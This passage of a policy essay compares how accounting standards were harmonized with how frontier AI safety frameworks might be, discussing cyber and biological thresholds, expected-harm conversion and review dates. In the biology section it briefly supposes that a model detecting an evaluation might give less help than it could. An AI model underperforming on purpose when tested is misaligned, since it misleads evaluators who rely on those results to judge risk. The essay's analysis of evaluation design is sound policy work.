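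That separation seems sensible, but it needs a neutral funder. FASB's experience suggests that a compulsory fee might work nearly as well, but it would require a law. The planned authority has no neutral funder and no power to charge companies that don't join.

Smaller developers worry about cost as well as influence. If a full audit cost $5 million, a company with $500 million in annual revenue would spend 1% of its revenue on it, while a company with $10 billion would spend 0.05%. A thirty-day wait before release would also hurt a company more if it had only one model to sell.

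李 reports that the working group expects to leave Meta and many developers of open models out of the first round of assessments. They could be assessed later if their models reached a certain level of capability. This keeps costs down, but the authority would write the benchmarks that determine who has to be tested, so three companies could influence when their rivals become subject to the rules. Critics fear that developers of open models would have little say in writing those rules. By contrast, when the sustainability frameworks merged, several people from the old bodies got seats on the new board.

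The Council on Foreign Relations article predicts a similar complaint from governments in Brussels, London, Seoul and Tokyo, which would hesitate to accept an American, industry-funded body as the judge of international standards. American regulators and companies reacted in much the same way to the London-based IASB in 2012, even though its members came from several countries.

Some smaller countries want to be able to assess AI themselves. Omelo reported in *Africa seeks control of AI safety as Eswatini launches standards centre* that Eswatini has launched a standards center, partly to make African businesses less dependent on outside assessments. Such a center could check whether a model works safely in local languages, which American tests may miss. Testing an unreleased frontier model would be much harder, because the center would need the developer's cooperation.

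### Two routes to an international standard

OpenAI has asked the US government to lead a global effort on standards for AI systems that improve themselves, Stan reported in September. At the UN Security Council on September 23, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called for national and international standards for frontier AI. The day before, 21 countries and the EU had called for international oversight.

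American leadership would have a practical advantage because the companies with the strongest models are American, and their own government can regulate them most easily. But other countries followed the EU in adopting IFRS after it had made the standards compulsory in a very large market. The United States has no compulsory federal safety standard, and in September its government chose self-regulation. It could much more easily persuade other countries to adopt an American standard if that standard were already compulsory in the United States.

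Britain is trying to start from shared principles. On November 30, Prime Minister Andy Burnham announced that Britain would use its 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of major economies, to seek a "Manchester Compact". The compact would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use, according to *We need to draw a line in the sand - humans must remain in control of AI* (UK Prime Minister's Office, November 2026). Business Quarter reported in *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (December 2026) that Burnham has indicated these principles should come before a British AI bill. The UK AI Security Institute may therefore have to wait some time for legal powers.

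The G20 includes China as well as the United States and the EU, so a G20 compact could cover developers that have signed neither the European code nor the White House accord. The compact would need a technical body to specify what kind of audit counts as "independent checks". Even with such a body, a common method might not result, since FASB and the IASB wrote different loan-loss rules after G20 leaders had pressed both to act.

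## What can be done now to keep later harmonization possible?

A G20 compact or an American standards authority could take years to produce a common way of testing AI models. In the meantime, companies will keep revising their own frameworks, and more laws and audits will come to depend on them. Governments and companies therefore have to decide how much to settle now, because the differences between frameworks may become too hard to remove if they wait too long, while acting too early may commit everyone to a bad test.

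### The case for waiting

Some accounting researchers doubt that companies should share a single set of rules. *Why Not Allow the FASB and IASB Standards to Compete* (Sunder and Dye, 2001) sets out seven arguments on each side of a proposal to let each American company choose between FASB's rules and the IASB's. Opponents feared a race to the bottom and doubted that most investors could follow the technical differences. Supporters expected competition to produce more efficient standards and to protect the boards from interest groups.

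Sunder (2009), in *Roadmap for Potential Use of Financial Statements*, a letter to the SEC, argued that half a century of experience had shown that standard setters struggle to tell in advance which rule will work better. A board with a worldwide monopoly would find it even harder, because it would have no other rules to compare with its own. Sunder wanted each company to pick one set of rules and keep it for at least five years, which would stop it from switching just before a bad result.

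The Frankfurt Stock Exchange had already run something close to this experiment. Companies on its New Market had to use either the international standards or US GAAP, and otherwise faced the same regulation. According to a summary by Knowledge at Wharton, Leuz (2003), in *IAS Versus U.S. GAAP*, compared 80 companies, split roughly evenly between the two standards, and found that both groups' shares had about the same bid-ask spreads and turnover. So two standards can coexist without much harm to investors, at least when one exchange enforces both. But Sunder wanted competition mainly to reveal the better standard, and the competition in Frankfurt did not do that.

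*Monopoly versus Competition in Setting Accounting Standards* (Jamal and Sunder, 2014) gives a more successful example from telephony, where volunteers competed with the official standards body and helped bring about free video calls. But callers could see the benefit immediately, and it is harder to see whether a safety test works. Competition is also hard to arrange. Canada nominally had two accounting standard setters from 1981 to 1998, and Richardson (2011), in *Regulatory competition in accounting*, concluded from that case that a new body faces many obstacles.

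The argument for competition between standards is weaker for AI. An investor who distrusts a company's accounts can pay less for its shares, so the company bears some of the cost of choosing a bad standard. Most people a dangerous model might harm have no such influence. AI companies also write their own rules, whereas Sunder wanted companies to choose between rules written by separate boards.

Another reason to wait is that formal standards bodies are slow. Roberts and Ziosi, in *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?*, interviewed 50 experts on AI standards, using fairness in language models as their case study. An ISO standard takes 18 to 36 months to write. In August 2024, OpenAI's GPT-4o completed an average of 1.7 steps of a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, though it was given less compute than later models. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed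 the whole attack in six of ten attempts. An ISO standard on this subject that was started in August 2024 and took two years to write would have appeared four months after Mythos Preview's result.

Roberts and Ziosi therefore want formal bodies to write general rules for well-established problems, which they call the "trailing edge", while faster groups, such as industry consortia and government AI institutes, write the detailed tests. The problem of speed applies fully to severe risks, but some of their interviewees' doubts apply less. For example, one interviewee pointed out that an American rule of thumb for detecting discrimination would be illegal to use in Britain, but governments disagree much less about whether mass deaths are unacceptable.

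A common test could also spread a mistake. Suppose four companies each use a different test for a dangerous ability, and each test has a 10% chance of missing it. If the errors are independent, the chance that all four miss it is 1 in 10,000. If the companies share one test, the chance is 1 in 10. Real tests would not be fully independent, because companies borrow methods from one another. One company's warning also helps only if the others hear about it. Even so, the risk of a shared mistake is a good reason to let companies run their own tests alongside any common one.

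### The case against waiting

Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) warn in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* that early design choices can limit later ones, using the internet as their example. Its first protocols served a small community whose members trusted one another. In 1988 a graduate student released a program to count the connected machines, and it spread out of control, compromising 5–10% of them within a day. Researchers had known about such weaknesses for years, but policymakers responded to individual incidents and left the underlying design alone. By 2002 so many companies and users depended on the network that its security flaws were effectively locked in.

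The internet is an imperfect comparison for AI. Computers on the internet have to use the same protocols to communicate, so nobody could easily fix the design alone, whereas AI models from different companies have little need to be compatible. This makes lock-in less likely, but it also gives the companies less reason to agree on standards. Several of Roberts and Ziosi's interviewees thought this was why some leading AI companies, including OpenAI, had largely stayed away from formal standards work.

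A more direct reason to act early, from Anterola and colleagues, is that thresholds that can't be compared weaken everyone's safeguards. A company with a loose threshold, or one that outsiders can't check, can release its models sooner and still claim to meet the same kind of commitment as its competitors. A stricter company releases later but can't prove that it is stricter, so it comes under pressure to loosen its own threshold. A common minimum would reduce this pressure by making the weakest thresholds visible, and some authority could later enforce it if given the power.

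Waiting can also go on indefinitely. Anthropic put off setting a cyber threshold and later abandoned it. It had a reasonable argument for waiting, which Stelling and colleagues quote from the earlier policy: some abilities might turn out not to need stricter safeguards, perhaps because defenders could use them too. In April 2026 OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed the simulated network attack in two of ten attempts, and OpenAI classified it as High and added safeguards. Anthropic's Mythos Preview completed it in six of ten, but Anthropic's policy had no cyber threshold.

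The two sides mostly address different parts of a standard. Roberts and Ziosi object to slow bodies writing detailed tests. Bommasani and colleagues want early choices that leave room for change, including ways to replace a measure that stops working. Governments and companies could follow both by agreeing now on definitions, records and revision dates, while keeping the tests easy to replace.

### Where AI differs from accounting

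Coordination should be easier in AI than in accounting because fewer companies are involved. About 10,000 companies filed reports with the SEC when it considered IFRS, while about a dozen AI companies have published frameworks. One laboratory could plausibly run the same test on every leading model. But each refusal to join a common standard matters more in AI, because the model of the company that stays out may cause a disaster, whereas investors can avoid the shares of a listed company that keeps bad accounts.

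Faster change makes a detailed standard go out of date sooner, but it also gives companies frequent chances to adopt a shared test with little extra work.

The secrecy of safety tests makes harmonization harder. FASB can publish its rules in full, but a published safety test can lose its value once models train on it. Accounting has a milder form of this problem since, as Sunder points out, banks invent financial products to get around the rules. But investors can read an accounting rule and ask whether a bank is following its intent, whereas with a secret test they have to trust whoever holds it.

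Accountants also have money as a common unit. AI companies have no equivalent, so it is hard to say whether one company's threshold is stricter than another's.

Finally, the harms that safety frameworks address are rare and extreme. A bank that expects 1% of its loans to fail will find out within a few years whether it was right, and can correct its method. An AI company that estimates the risk of a sophisticated biological attack has almost no past attacks of that kind to check its estimate against. This weakens the case for letting standards compete, because experience may not show which one is better until after a catastrophe. It is also a reason to be modest about any common standard, since a bad one could stay in use for years without anyone noticing.

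### Shared definitions, with room for additions

The least demanding design feature is a shared vocabulary that companies can extend with their own terms, much as governments can add requirements to the ISSB's global baseline for sustainability reporting. If two companies agree on what counts as a novice, an attempt, or a test with safeguards off, readers can at least tell whether their results measure the same thing.

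Even "frontier AI" has no single meaning. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) applies the term to general-purpose models and systems that are no more than a year behind the best on a broad set of tests. The Frontier Model Forum uses a similar definition but covers only models. If a company gave a two-year-old model much better software tools, and the combination performed almost as well as the newest systems, the first definition would cover it but the second probably would not, because the model itself is old. Laws often use computing power or revenue instead, which could produce a third answer.

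A shared definition can leave out something dangerous. A specialized biology model might do badly on general tests and still be very useful for making a weapon, so it would fall outside both definitions. Companies can also agree on words without agreeing on what they mean in practice. Anthropic's lower threshold for biological weapons reads much like OpenAI's. But according to Anterola and colleagues, Anthropic said in April 2026 that it was hard to be confident whether a model had passed it. Defining testing conditions is therefore probably more useful than trying again to perfect the threshold's wording.

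### A conversion table between frameworks

A conversion table would show how one company's thresholds correspond to another's, as foreign companies' reconciliations once did for profits under IFRS and US GAAP. It would let each company keep its own framework while a regulator compared them. The difficulty is finding a unit for the comparison, and Anterola and colleagues proposed one in July 2026. For cyberattacks and biological weapons, they convert thresholds into expected harm:

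**expected harm = number of attempts × chance of success × harm per success**

Suppose criminals make 1,000 attempts a year at a certain kind of attack, and each success does $1 million in damage. If 2% of attempts succeed, the expected harm is $20 million a year. If an AI model raises the success rate to 3%, expected harm rises to $30 million, so the model adds $10 million. If the model also makes attacks easier to launch and attempts rise to 1,500, expected harm rises to $45 million, so the model adds $25 million.

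The next step is to repeat the calculation for each kind of attack, add up the results, and adjust the total for who can use the model. Anterola and colleagues count access through a public online service as 1 and measure other kinds of access against it. They give a model that anyone can download a value of 2, because users can remove its safeguards. In the example, the added harm would rise from $10 million to $20 million. If the company admitted only vetted customers and cut attackers' access to 1% of the public level, the added harm would be $100,000.

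Expressing thresholds as amounts of harm gives frameworks of different types a common scale. An analyst can do this for OpenAI's High cyber threshold, which describes an ability, by estimating how much that ability would raise the number or success of attacks. Google DeepMind's threshold already refers to added harm, so the two could be compared once Google DeepMind said how much harm it considers severe.

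The table could fail if companies or regulators treated rough estimates as measurements, or used it as an excuse for leaving weak thresholds alone.

### Cyberattacks: a usable test and a rough estimate

Anterola and colleagues start from an outside estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, with a plausible range of $100 billion to $1 trillion. They divide this among ten kinds of attack. For phishing and similar account theft, they assume 80 million attempts a year, a 10% success rate and $10,000 lost per success, for a total of $80 billion. They then assume that a model like Mythos Preview would add 20% more attempts, or 16 million, and that 12% of these would succeed, adding $19.2 billion in harm.

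Across all ten kinds of attack, they estimate the following yearly totals:

| Who can use the model | If cybercrime already costs $100 billion | $500 billion | $1 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anyone, by downloading it | $27.2 billion | $135.8 billion | $271.6 billion |
| Anyone, through an online service | $13.6 billion | $67.9 billion | $135.8 billion |
| Anyone, with safety filters | $7.9 billion | $39.3 billion | $78.7 billion |
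| Vetted customers | $0.06 billion | $0.32 billion | $0.63 billion |
| The company's own staff | Under $0.01 billion | Under $0.01 billion | Under $0.01 billion |

They compare these totals with $1 billion, the damage threshold in California's definition of catastrophic risk. The comparison is rough, because California's figure applies to a single incident and theirs is a yearly total of mostly small crimes. On the central estimate, a company would have to cut attackers' access to about 1.5% of the public level to keep the yearly total below $1 billion.

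Most of the inputs are assumptions. Anterola and colleagues chose the figures for the ten kinds of attack so that they would add up to $500 billion, and they had no measurements to support the values for different kinds of access. For attacks on large companies, they used a 60% success rate from the simulated network, but they got 8.4% when they multiplied separate estimates for each stage of such an attack. Using the lower figure would cut the added harm from these attacks from $18 billion to about $2.5 billion.

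Leaving out the help that AI gives defenders pushes the total up. If this help canceled three-quarters of the added harm from the most common attacks, the central total would fall to $30.7 billion. Leaving out any help that AI gives with attacks criminals would have attempted anyway pushes the total down. If the original 80 million phishing attempts also succeeded 12% of the time, the added harm from phishing would be $35.2 billion instead of $19.2 billion.

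The conclusion about public access is fairly robust, since even the lowest estimate in that row would have to be more than 13 times too high for the true figure to be below $1 billion. The conclusion about vetted customers is much weaker because it depends on how well a company can keep criminals out, which outsiders would have to measure.

The proposed minimum for cyberattacks does not depend on these dollar figures. A company would have to add safeguards once its model could complete the simulated 32-step attack at all, with a fixed computing budget, fixed software and a number of attempts set in advance. Both GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview would have met this condition in April 2026.

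Anterola and colleagues require the lower end of a statistical range for the success rate to be above zero, so that one lucky attempt doesn't decide the result. But with the method they chose, a single success always puts the lower end above zero, so the result depends heavily on the number of attempts. A model with a 5% chance of completing the attack on each attempt has a 40% chance of doing so at least once in 10 attempts and an 87% chance in 40. A common standard would have to specify the number of attempts, or companies could stay below the minimum by testing less.

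### Biology: a method without a number

For biological weapons, Anterola and colleagues use the same formula but count casualties and do not produce a total. An attacker has to succeed at several stages, and the chances multiply. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a group has a 40% chance of making a workable plan and a 1% chance of carrying out the practical work, which gives an overall chance of 0.4%. If AI doubles the first chance to 80%, the overall chance rises to only 0.8%, compared with 4% if AI instead raises the second chance to 10%.

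Most existing tests cover knowledge and planning, where models already do very well. The practical stages hold attackers back most, and there is far less evidence about how much AI helps with them. Anthropic's own trials with experts come closest to testing the whole process, but outsiders can't repeat them. In those trials, Claude Opus 4 improved people's scores by a factor of 1.82 and Opus 4.5 by 1.97, just short of the factor of 2 that Anthropic had chosen as a warning sign. Anthropic then judged Opus 4.6 slightly less helpful than Opus 4.5. The samples were small, so the differences could easily be chance, and a model that detected the trial might also have given less help than it could.

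Anterola and colleagues therefore describe the evidence that a minimum would need, mainly structured estimates from experts of how much AI helps at the practical stages. If no attacks happen, attack data can never confirm these estimates. Their work still shows that negotiating further over the wording of biological thresholds would achieve little until someone collects the evidence.

### AI research: an easy agreement on a high limit

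Automated AI research could worsen many different risks, so Anterola and colleagues measure the pace of AI progress rather than try to estimate the research's expected harm. Their proposed minimum applies when a model causes progress to run at five times its earlier trend for at least three months.

They chose this number because it fits the companies' existing texts. Suppose a company's models normally gain 12 points a year on an index of general ability. Anthropic's threshold involves doubling that pace, which would mean 24 points in a year, 12 more than usual. OpenAI's involves five times the pace for several months, which would mean 15 points in three months instead of 3, also 12 more than usual. Google DeepMind's text refers only to progress "substantially accelerating", which is vague enough to fit.

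On Anthropic's own version of the index, Opus 4.5 scored 145 and Mythos Preview scored 161 about four and a half months later. That rate of increase was 2.7 times the earlier trend, well below the proposed limit. METR's highest later estimate for Anthropic, 2.9, would also be below it. All three companies could therefore accept this minimum fairly easily, mainly because it is so permissive. It also takes effect late, because by the time it applies, the model that crossed the limit already exists and can speed up the next round of research.

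A company could avoid crossing the limit by delaying a model's release, because the calculation uses release dates. If Anthropic had released Mythos Preview 100 days later with the same score, the figure would have been about 1.5 instead of 2.7. Anterola and colleagues suggest outside audits if companies do this. Internal completion dates would be better than release dates, but auditors would need access to company records to check them.

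### Expiry and review dates

An expiry date makes a rule lapse unless someone renews it, while a review date only requires someone to reconsider it. Both counter inertia, because people who want to keep an old rule have to defend it. Accounting offers a precedent for reviews. Since 2009, FASB's parent foundation has had a process for studying the effects of new standards once they are in force.

Without something like this, rulebooks tend to grow. FASB had issued 168 statements by July 2009 and another 200 updates by January 2022. Waymire and Basu, in *The Social Value of FASB*, want any successor to FASB to make modest, provisional recommendations and revise them as knowledge improves. AI needs such revision even more than accounting does. Leading models solve about 93% of Cybench, a set of hacking tasks, so it can no longer distinguish well between them.

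Reviews can become a formality. Waymire and Basu complain that reviews of FASB's standards fall far short of measuring whether the benefits exceed the costs. This is hard even with decades of data. They cite a study of 138 standards that found no significant effect on share prices for 104 of them, or for the set as a whole. An AI standard would be more likely to get a meaningful review if its drafters wrote down in advance what would count as failure, such as most leading models scoring above 90%.

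If a minimum requirement expired before anyone had agreed on a replacement, companies that disliked it could get rid of it by delaying the talks. The SEC avoided this in 1973 by keeping the old accounting rules in force until FASB changed them. For AI, a specific test could expire while the duty to test for the same danger continued.

Some parts of a standard should not change at every review. If AI progress doubled in speed each year, it would be eight times as fast after three years. But if reviewers reset the baseline each year to the previous year's pace, they would see only a doubling each time, and the fivefold limit would never apply. Anterola and colleagues recommend a fixed baseline for this reason.

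### Few permitted options

Each choice a standard leaves open multiplies the ways to comply with it. If companies can test with or without tools, with safeguards on or off, and with one attempt or ten, they have eight possible protocols, so four companies could all follow the standard and each run a different test. Settling two of these choices would leave only two protocols. The IASB removed options from its standards for similar reasons, and FASB most often cites reducing diverse practices as its reason for starting a project, according to Hu and Wu in *Rational Inattention and Social Value of Standardization*.

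Waymire and Basu suggest that investors may gain more from companies all using the same standard than from which standard they use. This is only partly true of safety tests. If it were fully true, companies should settle on a reasonable protocol soon and stop looking for the best one. But while a mediocre accounting rule still lets investors compare companies, a safety test that misses a dangerous ability could give every company the same false reassurance.

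Removing options can also force a test onto models it doesn't suit. If anyone can download a model and remove its safeguards, testing it with the safeguards on does little to measure the danger. The standard could address both problems by requiring every company to publish its result from one common protocol and allowing results from others. It would also need to make companies explain any large difference between the results. Otherwise, they could obscure a worrying common result by publishing several reassuring ones of their own.

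### A trigger for moving together

A trigger is a condition, agreed in advance, that makes everyone switch at the same time. The EU used a date as its trigger, requiring listed companies to adopt IFRS from 2005. Companies could also agree to switch once enough of them have signed, like the four companies in the earlier example.

Requiring all four signatures would protect the first companies to sign but also give every company a veto. If three signatures were enough, the first three companies would each lose 6 until the fourth joined, assuming the earlier switching cost of 30. The fourth would have a reason to join unless its tests were weak and it preferred to keep its results hard to compare, in which case only a regulator could make it join.

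A trigger could also depend on an event, such as a model first completing a certain simulated attack. This would give companies time to prepare while the danger was still some way off. But a company could delay the trigger by not running the test or by withholding the result, so someone outside the company would have to run the test.

Companies would also need a reason to keep using the common protocol, because otherwise they could drop it as soon as they expected a bad result. Sunder's five-year restriction on switching would be far too long for tests that go out of date within months, but a company could promise to use the protocol for its next two major models.

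Each company now replaces its tests on its own schedule, so one may have just paid for a new test when another is ready to switch. If companies gave their tests for the same risk a common expiry date, they would all need a replacement at the same time, when adopting a shared test would cost them least. They could agree on that date now, before anyone knows what the new test should contain.
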